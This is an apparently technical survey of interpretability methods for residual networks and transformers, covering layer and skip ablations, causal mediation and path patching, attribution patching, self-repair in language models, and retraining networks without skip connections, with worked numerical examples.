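The score is a maximum, so one unusual position can make it high, and low scores are therefore more informative. Even low scores could partly reflect the small size of what a layer adds. Csordás and colleagues found that layers in the second half add much less relative to the length of the stream, and removing a small addition from a long stream hardly changes what later branches receive. The low scores therefore do not show whether later layers would respond to the same content at a larger size.

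### The same test on protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 26 protein language models from seven families, which treat amino acids as tokens. Some predict tokens from left to right, so the original procedure applies. Others fill in hidden tokens using context on both sides, so they have no "future" positions.

For those models, the researchers hid 15 per cent of the tokens. They skipped a layer at a random 20 to 80 per cent of the hidden positions and a random 20 to 80 per cent of the visible ones. They then measured the effect at the hidden positions where they had not skipped the layer.

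Most model families had a depth profile like Llama's. In ESM2, the late layers' weak influence was already visible at 35 million parameters and clear at 150 million. In the 15-billion-parameter version, a large share of the layers in the second half could each be skipped with little effect on later computation.

The models that do not work from left to right also had a region of weak influence near the start. In ESM3, which uses protein structure and function as well as sequence, the weakest effects were mainly in the earliest layers. ProGen3 had the usual profile, but the profile was not more pronounced in larger models. ProGen3 activates only some of its weights for each token, which may help it use its depth.

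Siji and colleagues note that neighbouring layers in the weak regions also had high CKA similarity, but CKA is biased toward large signals, so this is not independent confirmation. The main tests used 40 randomly chosen proteins and did not control for length, so the profile may differ for much longer proteins.

### Why small damage is hard to interpret

If deleting a branch does little damage, other branches may supply the same information. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) favours this explanation and suggests that skip connections let training form an ensemble of shallow sub-networks, so no single path is essential. It cites as support self-repair, in which other components make up for a missing one.

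Alternatively, each branch may slightly improve an answer already in the stream. *Visualizing Residual Networks*, a student project by Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), gives an example from a 50-layer residual network. For one channel, they collected the nine images that activated it most strongly after each of three successive blocks. The number showing tandem bicycles rose from one to six to nine. They selected this example, but three of four randomly chosen channels from the same blocks also showed some refinement. The skip explains part of the resemblance between blocks, so the evidence for refinement is the channels' increasing selectivity.

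Deleting branches in pairs can help distinguish these explanations. If two branches are redundant, removing both should do far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. The combined damage should be closer to that sum if each branch adds its own small improvement. The smooth rise in error that Veit and colleagues found does not distinguish the explanations, because it mixes results from many random combinations of blocks.

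*Ablate and Rescue* (2026) offers a more direct test, designed for models with several parallel residual streams. It removes two signals, restores one, and computes

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{KL divergence with one restored}}{\text{KL divergence with both removed}}$$

The same calculation works for two branches, A and B. Suppose the divergence is 2.0 with both removed, 0.2 with only A restored, and 0.3 with only B restored. The recoveries are 90 and 85 per cent, so either branch is nearly sufficient without the other.

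The test may also be too insensitive to detect the damage. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, using different scoring methods. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much when they compared the likelihoods the model gave to the possible answers, but deleting middle and late layers also did substantial damage when the model had to write out its answer.

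When Qwen3-8B had to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, deleting just one layer could lower its accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Layer 35, near the end of the model, was among the most damaging layers to delete.

This need not conflict with Csordás and colleagues' results. A model writes a solution one token at a time, and the late layers affect each token as the model predicts it. Small errors also accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets a 50-step solution fully right 61 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step, that falls to 22 per cent.

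Accumulated errors do not fully explain the damage from deleting layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted single layers from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some deletions sharply reduced scores on GSM8K and a programming test, while scores for summarising news articles remained largely stable. They also gave the models 200 short sums and checked only the first token of each answer. Deleting layers near the middle of Llama still greatly reduced accuracy, even though the model did not have to write out any steps. In Qwen, deleting layer 23 sharply increased the number of unbalanced parentheses in code.

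Scoring a model's written answers can also exaggerate the damage from a deletion. Shrestha and colleagues found that some deletions from Mistral led to badly formatted code blocks, which an automatic grader may reject even if the program is correct. By contrast, deleting Mistral's layer 24 made it ramble after giving a valid answer, without a corresponding drop in its score.

These studies make it hard to call a layer unnecessary based on one benchmark. Removing the layer may have only a small effect on multiple-choice accuracy but still eliminate an ability the benchmark doesn't test.

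### Why large damage from deleting a skip is hard to interpret

Deleting a skip usually changes the state much more than deleting a branch. Suppose the skip carries (100, 0) on every input and the branch adds (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on the answer. When the branch adds (0, 1), RMSNorm turns the sum into about (1.41, 0.01) for the next layer. Without the skip, the next layer gets (0, 1.41), which is unlike anything it received in training. The output could change completely even though the skip carried no information about the answer. Replacing the skipped signal with its mean, (100, 0), would leave the output unchanged.

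In *Attention is not all you need* (2021), Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas removed the skips from three trained language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They measured how much the states of different tokens differed at each layer. Without skips, the states rapidly became nearly identical.

This happens because attention averages token states. Suppose two tokens have states 0 and 1, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. After one round of averaging, the states are 0.4 and 0.6, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.2. With a skip, the states are 0.4 and 1.6, and the difference is 1.2. Dong and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, a network of attention layers alone loses these differences even faster than repeated averaging with fixed weights would, because the attention weights become more even as the tokens become more alike.

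Dong and colleagues' experiment shows that the skips keep tokens distinct in these models, which almost any task would require, but not which information a particular skip carried for a particular answer. They also caution that removing the skips causes a "drastic distribution shift in the MLP input" and expect the collapse to slow with retraining.

The immediate damage from removing skips is also weak evidence of whether a network could learn to do without them. *Tailor* (2023) removes all the skips from a trained ResNet-50 with only a small loss of accuracy, but a speech-recognition network in the same study failed to converge without them.

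### Practical controls

An experimenter should use at least two replacement values, such as zero and the mean. If the results disagree, as in the exclusive-or network, the ranking depends on the replacement value. It also helps to report a continuous measure, such as the KL divergence from the original output, alongside accuracy on several tasks. Li and Janson recommend comparing the ablated model's predictions with the original model's predictions instead of the correct answers. Otherwise, a deletion that happens to correct some mistakes can look harmless while changing what the model does.

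Removing a signal changes the length of the state as well as its content. One control restores the original length by rescaling what remains. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) applied this control to layers that update a small internal model while reading text. Removing one term from the update raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.77 to 13.15. With the original length restored, perplexity was 13.13, so the change in length explained little of the damage. But the length had hardly changed, since the rescaling averaged only 1.7 per cent.

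*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used a different control, a random vector. It replaced a language model's state at one token position with either a state from a matched prompt or a random vector scaled to the original state's length. The random vector disrupts the state without importing content from another prompt, so comparing the two replacements helps separate the effects of disruption and content.

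A control for deleting a branch is to keep the branch and subtract from the stream a random vector of the same length as the branch's output. Suppose deleting the branch raises the loss by 0.30. If subtracting the random vector raises it by 0.28, almost any disturbance of that size would have done as much damage. If it raises the loss by only 0.02, the direction of the branch's output matters. This control is lenient because most random directions have little effect on later layers. A stricter test replaces the branch's output with its output on another input, rescaled to the same length.

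Instead of setting a skip's signal to zero, the experimenter can replace it with its mean or with the signal from another input, which keeps the state closer to its usual range. Rescaling the remaining branch output would not be enough in a Pre-LN network, because the next branch normalises its input and would still receive the same unfamiliar direction.

It also helps to check which token positions cause the damage. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) removed one direction from the residual stream across a band of layers in 19 language models. In Gemma-2-27B, perplexity rose by a factor of 15.4. With the first token left unchanged, it rose by only 10 per cent, and by at most 1.3 per cent in the other 18 models. The behaviour under study still largely disappeared, so most of the general damage was unrelated to the loss of that behaviour. Exempting every position with an unusually large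 activation from the removal worked less well, leaving Gemma's perplexity at 2.61 times its original value.

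## Separating a component's direct effect from its effect through later layers

Deleting a layer's output (an ablation) can change a prediction in two ways. The layer's signal no longer travels along the skip connections to the network's output, and later layers receive a different input, so they add something different. The ablation measures the combined effect. To separate the two, the experimenter has to control which later components' outputs can change.

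### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" come from causal mediation analysis, which divides a cause's effect among the paths it takes. *Images Speak Louder than Words* (2024) gives the example of strength training, which can affect an athlete's performance both directly and through muscle relaxation. Judea Pearl proposed a standard definition of the indirect effect in 2001.

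McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define three effects of changing a component in a neural network:

- **Total effect:** change the component and let everything after it respond.
- **Direct effect:** change the component but hold all the others at their original values.
- **Indirect effect:** leave the component alone, but give the later components the values they would have if it had changed.

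In the exclusive-or network, $y = x_1 + x_2 - 2h$, suppose $x_2$ is 1 and $x_1$ changes from 0 to 1:

| Run | $x_1$ at the output | $h$ | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Direct | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
| Indirect | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output unit only adds its inputs. A transformer's final state is also a sum, so a component's effects on it add up until the final normalisation rescales them. Only components at the token position where the model makes its prediction can affect that prediction directly, because a later attention head has to move signals from other positions to that one.

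*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) instead changed the prompt and measured how the change affected a language model's output through individual neurons and other components. In its gender-bias example, it compared the probabilities of two continuations of the prompt "The nurse said that". One intervention replaced "nurse" with "man". According to the survey *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network.

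The prompt's indirect effect through a neuron is the change in output when only that neuron takes its value from the altered prompt. In McGrath and colleagues' terms, this is the neuron's total effect, because every later layer can respond to the change. So "indirect effect" can mean different things in two papers about the same experiment.

### Why the effects need not add up

Effects stop adding up when two routes meet before a nonlinear layer. In the two-block network used earlier, the second block receives $s$, the sum of the skipped input and the first branch's output, and returns $s + s^2$. The table combines signals from the inputs 1 and 0:

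| Skipped signal | First branch | $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An experimenter can run the network on an input of 1 and replace the branch's signal with its value for an input of 0. This is called noising, and it lowers the output from 6 to 2, an effect of 4. In denoising, the experimenter runs the network on 0 and inserts the branch's value for 1, which raises the output from 0 to 2, an effect of only 2. Both are forms of activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run.

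Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, trace the difference to an interaction between the component and the signals that bypass it. Of the total change of 6, the branch alone accounts for 2, the skip alone for 2, and their interaction (the cross term from the path expansion) for 2. Noising includes the interaction and denoising leaves it out. Every component in a transformer has a bypass of this kind because of the skip connections. (Pearl's "natural indirect effect" is the denoising value, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention that gives this name to the noising value.)

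The interaction between the component and the bypass is provably small if the change of input barely moves either one, or if the rest of the network is nearly linear over that range. In GPT-2 Small, noising and denoising ranked attention heads almost identically on subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On a name-completion task with less similar prompts, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it fell to 0.15.

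### Path patching

Path patching changes a component's signal along one route and holds the alternatives fixed. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) applied it to GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task that Li and Janson later used, where the answer is the name that appears only once. The procedure for attention heads is:

1. Choose a sender head and a receiver. The receiver can be the final residual stream or an input to a later head.
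2. Run the original prompt and a contrasting prompt, and store every head's output from both runs.
3. Run the original prompt again. Give the sender its output from the contrasting prompt, hold every other head at its original output, and save the value that arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more with the receiver set to the saved value. Let everything after the receiver respond, and measure the change in the logit difference between the two names.

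Ordinary activation patching does not hold the other heads fixed in step 3, so the sender's new value affects every later component. In the exclusive-or table, path patching from $x_1$ straight to the output gives the "direct" row, and activation patching gives the "total" row.

When the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. The procedure in *Interpretability in the Wild* recomputes MLP layers and normalisation, so this "direct" effect includes routes through MLPs, which direct logit attribution excludes. A study that reports direct effects therefore needs to state which components it held fixed.

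Choosing an intermediate head as the receiver can show where that head gets its information. *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) studied how language models handle syllogisms and found that one head depended strongly on four earlier heads, whose attention patterns identified them as induction heads. Activation patching on those four heads could have shown that they affected the answer, but not that they did so through this later head.

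### The name-completion circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* identified a circuit of 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that a name has appeared twice and pass on information about its position. The S-inhibition heads use that information to affect the name movers, which write the other name to the output. Two negative name movers push the output toward the wrong name.

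*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three main name movers changes the original logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, although this removal would be expected to destroy the answer. The 2022 study had found eight other heads with substantial direct effects after this removal and called them backup name movers. Gong and colleagues report that removing the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

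The circuit's boundary also depends on which other heads are intact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with those from a contrasting prompt, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit pushed toward the correct name while the circuit was intact, but toward the wrong name once the circuit's outputs were replaced.

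### Attribution patching

Testing every path separately is slow. Attribution patching estimates the effects from gradients instead. For a connection from sender $u$ to receiver $v$, the estimate is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the sender's outputs on the original and contrasting prompts, $Y$ is the quantity to explain, and $\mathrm{in}_v$ is the receiver's input. The gradient comes from the original run. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to estimate the effects of all the connections for a pair of prompts.

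The error comes from treating the network as linear. Suppose the first branch of the two-block network changes from 1 to 0 while the skipped input stays at 1:

| Route from the first branch | Exact effect | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the output | −1 | −1 |
| Through the second branch | −3 | −4 |
| Total | −4 | −5 |

The slope of the second branch falls from 4 to 2 during this change, but the estimate uses 4 throughout. Averaging the slope over the change, as Integrated Gradients does, gives 3 and removes the error. A ReLU unit that is off can cause a more serious error, because the estimate is zero even if the change would turn the unit on.

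Gong and colleagues tested how well several methods ranked the eight backup name movers above other heads. They measured this by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three versions of attribution patching scored between 0.58 and 0.67, and exact ablation of one head at a time scored 0.60. The backups contribute little while the name movers are working, so even an accurate measurement of the intact model, with no linear approximation, misses them.

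Gong and colleagues instead ablated each head with and without the name movers, and ranked heads by how much their effect grew when the name movers were removed. This ranking scored 0.94. The same comparison with attribution patching also scored 0.94, so the approximation itself was adequate for this task.

### Self-repair

In this example of self-repair, head A supports an answer with a direct effect of 2.0:

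| Component | Intact model | Head A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Later head B | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Later MLP | −1.1 | −0.5 | +0.6 |
| Everything else | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Logit | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

Later layers add back 1.4, so removing A lowers the logit by only 0.6. Head B takes over part of A's role, and the MLP, which had been cancelling part of A's signal, now cancels less. The MLP's behaviour resembles the erasure that Janiak and colleagues found in a four-layer model. From the total effect alone, an analyst could not tell these two responses apart, or distinguish A from a head with a direct effect of 0.6 and no compensation.

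McGrath and colleagues studied self-repair in a 32-layer Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport someone plays. For each prompt, they recorded every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top prediction. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, using 15 alternatives, and measured the direct effects again.

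For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. If the removal only disrupted later layers, the total effect should be at least as large. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more, while most other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLPs that had been lowering the top prediction's logit also lowered it less after the removal.

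The pattern was strongest at layer 23, where compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in the later layers' changes. In the middle layers, compensation restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, as in the example. Compensation came more from attention after early removals and more from MLPs after later ones. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, a method of randomly disabling units during training that some researchers had suspected taught models to compensate.

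Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. In their main test, they ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In the example, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

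Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, which also appeared in other models. The repair was incomplete on average, but its size varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the MLP response came from a few neurons. In Llama-7B, the most active repairing neuron among the 11,008 in the last MLP layer made up for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons that did this varied by prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

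### Repair by normalisation

Some of the repair comes from the change in the final normalisation's scale. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after removal, and only normalisation follows the head, Rushing and Nanda's formula is

$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and its removal shortens the residual stream enough to make $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A rescaling of just 2 per cent has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5, without any other component changing its output.

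The replacement value also affects this. Rushing and Nanda examined one late head in Pythia-160M on the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 90.66 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 98.75 per cent when they used its mean output, and on all of them when they used zero.

They estimated that normalisation repaired around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, but described the figure as directional. They used only the 2 per cent of tokens with the largest direct effects and limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. The paper also describes 30 per cent as normalisation's share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the head A example, 30 per cent of the direct effect would be 0.6, but 30 per cent of the repair would be 0.42. The evidence shows that normalisation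 contributes to self-repair, but not how much it usually contributes.

### Backup or released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components respond in proportion to the signal they receive, in the intact model as well as the damaged one. The word "repair" suggests instead that a component switches on when it detects a failure. They tested their claim on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, using a task of judging whether statements were true or false.

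In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons' signal gradually, with a strength $\lambda$ of 1 for the original statement and −1 for a matched statement with the opposite answer. They then measured each later direction's contribution to the correct verdict. Within this range, the contribution was approximately

$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

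Suppose "own" is 1 and $\gamma$ is −2. The direction contributes −1 in the intact model, +1 when $\lambda$ is 0, and +3 when $\lambda$ is −1. Its contribution changes from opposing the verdict to supporting it, although its response to the signal follows the same line in all three cases.

Of 81 later directions, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths left out of the fit, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. These results are good evidence against a sudden switch in these directions, but weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation, because the main experiments covered one task and only directions whose weights pointed to words about truth or falsity.

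Normalisation explained at most 4.5 per cent of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The experiments differ too much to compare these figures directly. Removing a whole head often shortens the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's value with its value from a matched statement need not.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that released opposition accounted for only part of the repair in GPT-2 XL. With ten heads removed, the repair was 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from a response that the paper relates to increased contributions from later attention layers. With twenty or more heads removed, that response was at least twice as large as the released opposition. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions, since a component that switches from opposing an answer to supporting it fits both descriptions.

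### Which effect measures importance

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acted in the intact network is responsible for an output, or the layers that compensate when it is removed. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw made no difference to whether it broke, but it still caused the break.

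One solution is to hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle and ask what difference Suzy's throw made. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) applies this idea to GPT-2 Small by holding samples of later components at their original values. The backup name movers had a larger effect than the main ones when every head could change (0.74 against 0.14), but a smaller effect when some later components were held fixed (0.60 against 1.16).

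Total effect is still the right measure for predicting what removing a component will do. Rushing and Nanda also consider it adequate for finding circuits, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Their argument is reasonable for a head whose effect falls from 2.0 to 0.6, but less convincing for the three name movers, because removing all three together reduced the logit difference by only 11 per cent.

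Direct effects avoid that problem in explanations of how the intact network reached its answer, but they undervalue components that work through others. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a model that classifies sprays of particles. One head had a direct effect of −2.48, which alone suggests that it was harmful. But adding it to a circuit of four other heads improved performance more than the preceding additions had. An explanation of the intact network therefore needs to include the paths into later components as well as the direct path.

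A small effect from removing one component does not always indicate self-repair, either. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found that removing a group of 21 heads changed many of a vision-language model's answers. In 85.5 per cent of those cases, no single head's removal changed the answer. Removing individual heads still reduced the margin, so each head may have been supplying part of the support for the answer.

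### Activations that no input produces

All of these methods combine activations from different runs. In the exclusive-or table, holding $h$ at 0 while both inputs were 1 gave an output of 2, and the run used to measure the indirect effect gave −1. The intact network never produces either value. Rushing and Nanda warn that models did not learn to respond sensibly to such states, so some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of the intervention.

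The objection is not a reason to reject all mixed states, because separating two routes means giving them values they would not normally have together. But their distance from normal activations can vary a lot. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, these are strengths of 1 and −1. Replacing the neuron's value with zero gives a strength of −4, far outside the range where they found a linear response.

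Some evidence suggests that self-repair is more than a reaction to unfamiliar activations. When Gong and colleagues repeated their test with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, their method ranked the backups with an AUC of only 0.40, compared with 0.94 for the three name movers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also found, in an image model, that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed rather than the size of the disturbance. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, repair occurred even when heads stayed active with less precise weights, though the test deliberately used a poor method of reducing precision.

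*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) proposes defining these effects by changing the background conditions and letting every part of the model follow its usual rules, rather than overriding a component. For a neural network, that would presumably mean comparing real inputs, so every activation would be one the network can produce. But it would be difficult to find two inputs that differ in one component's activation and barely differ in the others.

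Using more similar prompts is a simpler way to keep the mixed state close to normal, but it can hide part of the mechanism. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues only swapped the names in the name-completion task, noising and denoising mostly agreed. But the contrasting prompt still contained a repeated name, and noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26. When the contrasting prompts had no repeated name, one of those heads ranked second.

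## Retraining without a skip connection

Retraining a network without a skip connection avoids the unfamiliar states that interventions can create, because every layer learns from the signals it will receive. However, retraining produces a network with different weights. It can show whether a network needs the skip to learn a solution or to represent one, but not what the skip does in the original network.

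In the exclusive-or network, $x_1 + x_2 - 2h$, the direct connections supply the whole output for the inputs 01 and 10. Without them, a single hidden ReLU unit cannot solve the problem, because no weighted sum of the inputs puts 01 and 10 on one side and 00 and 11 on the other. Two hidden units can:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

A network retrained with two hidden units could therefore get every pattern right without direct connections. The extra unit would carry the signal that the direct connections carried in the original network, so this result would not mean that those connections had contributed nothing.

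### Whether an MLP can absorb its skip

In *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, Mijoski and Karbevski (2026) asked more generally whether an MLP without a skip can compute exactly the same function as the residual block $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ using the same number of hidden units, $N$. The stream has $d$ units, $N$ is at least $d$, and the MLPs have no biases.

For the gated MLPs common in current language models, the answer is always no. A gated MLP computes

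$$W_{\mathrm{down}}\big(g(W_{\mathrm{gate}}x)\odot(W_{\mathrm{val}}x)\big)$$

where $g$ is a function such as SiLU or GELU that is smooth at zero and equals zero there. Each hidden unit multiplies two signals. When $x$ is close to zero, both signals are at most proportional to its size, so their product shrinks with the square of that size. The skipped signal shrinks only in proportion to $x$.

With a single unit in the stream, the MLP's output near zero is about $kx^2$ for some constant $k$. To replace the skipped signal, $k$ would have to be 100 when the signal is 0.01 and 1,000 when it is 0.001, so no fixed weights can do both. Extra hidden units don't help because they have the same limitation.

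Stacking more blocks doesn't help either. At an input of zero, every gated branch has a Jacobian of zero, so only the order-zero path in the path expansion contributes. The Jacobian of the whole residual stack is therefore the identity matrix, whereas the Jacobian of a stack without skips is zero.

MLPs with ordinary ReLU or GELU units can sometimes absorb the skip. ReLU splits into two halves:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12|z| + \tfrac12 z$$

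Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights turns $z$ into $-z$. The first half stays the same, and the activation changes by $-z$ overall. GELU behaves the same way, with a smooth curve in place of $|z|$. An MLP can therefore replace the skip by reversing a set of units, $S$, whose changes add up to $x$. This requires

$$W_{\mathrm{down}}[:,S]\;W_{\mathrm{up}}[S,:] = -I$$

where the brackets select the outgoing and incoming weights of the units in $S$. Mijoski and Karbevski prove that no other method works, except possibly for special weights, such as those of two units with parallel incoming weights. The set must contain at least $d$ units.

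Their theorem assumes at least two units in the stream, but a single unit is enough to show the idea. The block $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, since both give 0 for positive $x$ and $x$ for negative $x$. If the outgoing weight changes from −1 to −0.9, the block gives $0.1x$ instead of 0 for positive $x$. A single ReLU unit without a bias always gives 0 on one side of zero, so it can no longer match the block. Two units can match it, with $0.1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

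In general, the condition consists of $d^2$ equations, and the weights that satisfy it form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy it with probability zero. A wider MLP offers more choices of $S$, but each choice must still satisfy all $d^2$ equations.

Giving only the skipless MLP more hidden units solves the problem. For almost all weights, the minimum number of extra units is $d$. This works because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$, so a pair of opposed units can pass a signal through unchanged. With $d = 768$ units in the stream and 3,072 hidden units, the skipless version would need 3,840 hidden units, a quarter more.

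These results concern exact equality for every input. In the one-unit example, an outgoing weight of −0.9999 fails the condition, but using $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ anyway would cause an error of at most 0.01 per cent of the input. Mijoski and Karbevski stress that two blocks can be different functions and still approximate each other closely.

The paper leaves MLPs with biases and stacks of ReLU or GELU blocks to future work. Its argument for gated MLPs would fail with biases, because a unit with a bias of $c$ in its gate can supply a linear term of size $g(c)$. The theorem also omits normalisation. In a Pre-LN block, the MLP cannot exactly absorb the skip connection, because doubling $x$ doubles the skipped signal but leaves $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(x))$ unchanged.

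Mijoski and Karbevski conclude that a retrained skipless block of equal width computes a different function from the original. But a second residual network trained from another random start would also compute a different function. The theorem does not establish how large the difference is or whether it affects any prediction.

### Training with only one kind of skip

A separate question is whether training can find a good solution without the skip. In *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, Babariya (2026) trained small GPT-style models from scratch with both kinds of skip, only one kind, or neither. The models with 10 million parameters were trained for 3,000 steps to predict characters in Shakespeare, and those with 124 million were trained for 20,000 steps to predict tokens of web text.

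The table gives the best validation loss, with standard deviations where there were several random seeds:

| Skips kept | 10M parameters | 124M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.499 (one run) | 4.577 ± 0.012 |
| Attention only | 1.580 ± 0.003 | 6.037 ± 0.355 |
| Feed-forward only | 3.350 ± 0.002 | 7.569 ± 0.001 |
| Neither | 3.356 (one run) | 7.584 (one run) |

In the smaller model, keeping only the attention skips nearly preserved normal performance, while keeping only the feed-forward skips was hardly better than keeping none. Keeping the attention skips also worked better in the larger model, where the worst of five runs with them (6.508) beat the best of five runs with feed-forward skips (7.568). But in that model, the attention skips alone no longer came close to preserving normal performance, and the results varied much more between seeds.

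In Babariya's first implementation, the smaller model reached a loss of about 3.35 with either kind of skip alone, so there was no asymmetry. A second implementation gave 1.600 with attention skips, but an attempt to reproduce this on different hardware gave 2.591 ± 0.544, with one of the three seeds reaching only 3.354. An eight-seed run with deterministic settings then gave the 1.580 in the table. Babariya did not find out why the reproduction failed.

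The two implementations differed in several ways, including how they chose validation batches. Noisy validation seems unlikely to explain the first result, because the recorded gradient in the first layer had also fallen to zero, to three decimal places, by step 300. This suggests the network had stopped learning properly.

Babariya also reports a mistake in a separate test of initialisation, which multiplied each layer's output by a constant throughout training. With a constant of 2, the attention-skip model seemed to recover to a loss of 1.54. But the optimiser, AdamW, adapts the step size for each weight and compensated for the constant within about 200 steps. Loss curves for constants from 0.25 to 4 overlapped almost completely, so the constant could not explain the recovery. The mistake did not affect the runs in the table.

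Another experiment kept the attention skips and limited how far back each attention layer could attend. When each position could attend only to itself, the 10M model's loss was 2.491. Letting each layer also attend to the previous character lowered the loss to 1.570. Babariya takes this as evidence that communication between positions matters to the recovery, though the same restriction would presumably also hurt a network with all its skips.

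The comparison with the table is more informative. The model with only feed-forward skips had full access to earlier characters but did worse (3.350) than the model that received only the current one. Without an attention skip, even the current character's signal has to pass through attention, which may mix it with the other characters' signals before the network has learned to keep them separate.

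This is a small study by one independent researcher, with short training runs, but the direction of the result has some outside support. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) also found that simply removing the attention skip harms training, and Babariya notes that the paper's results for the MLP skip were less severe.

### Vision transformers and skipless initialisation

Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues (2025), in *Always Skip Attention*, found the same asymmetry in a small vision transformer. Training it without feed-forward skips lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by about 2 per cent, while training it without attention skips lowered it by about 22 per cent. On the larger Tiny-ImageNet dataset, the model without attention skips failed to train. Removing the skips from ConvMixer, a similar network that uses convolutions instead of attention, changed its accuracy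 by less than 0.2 per cent.

Their explanation concerns conditioning. A matrix's condition number is the most it stretches any direction divided by the least, and a high value makes gradient descent slow or unstable. For example, a matrix that multiplies one unit by 1 and another by 0.001 has a condition number of 1,000. A skip connection adds the identity matrix, which changes the multipliers to 2 and 1.001 and lowers the condition number to about 2.

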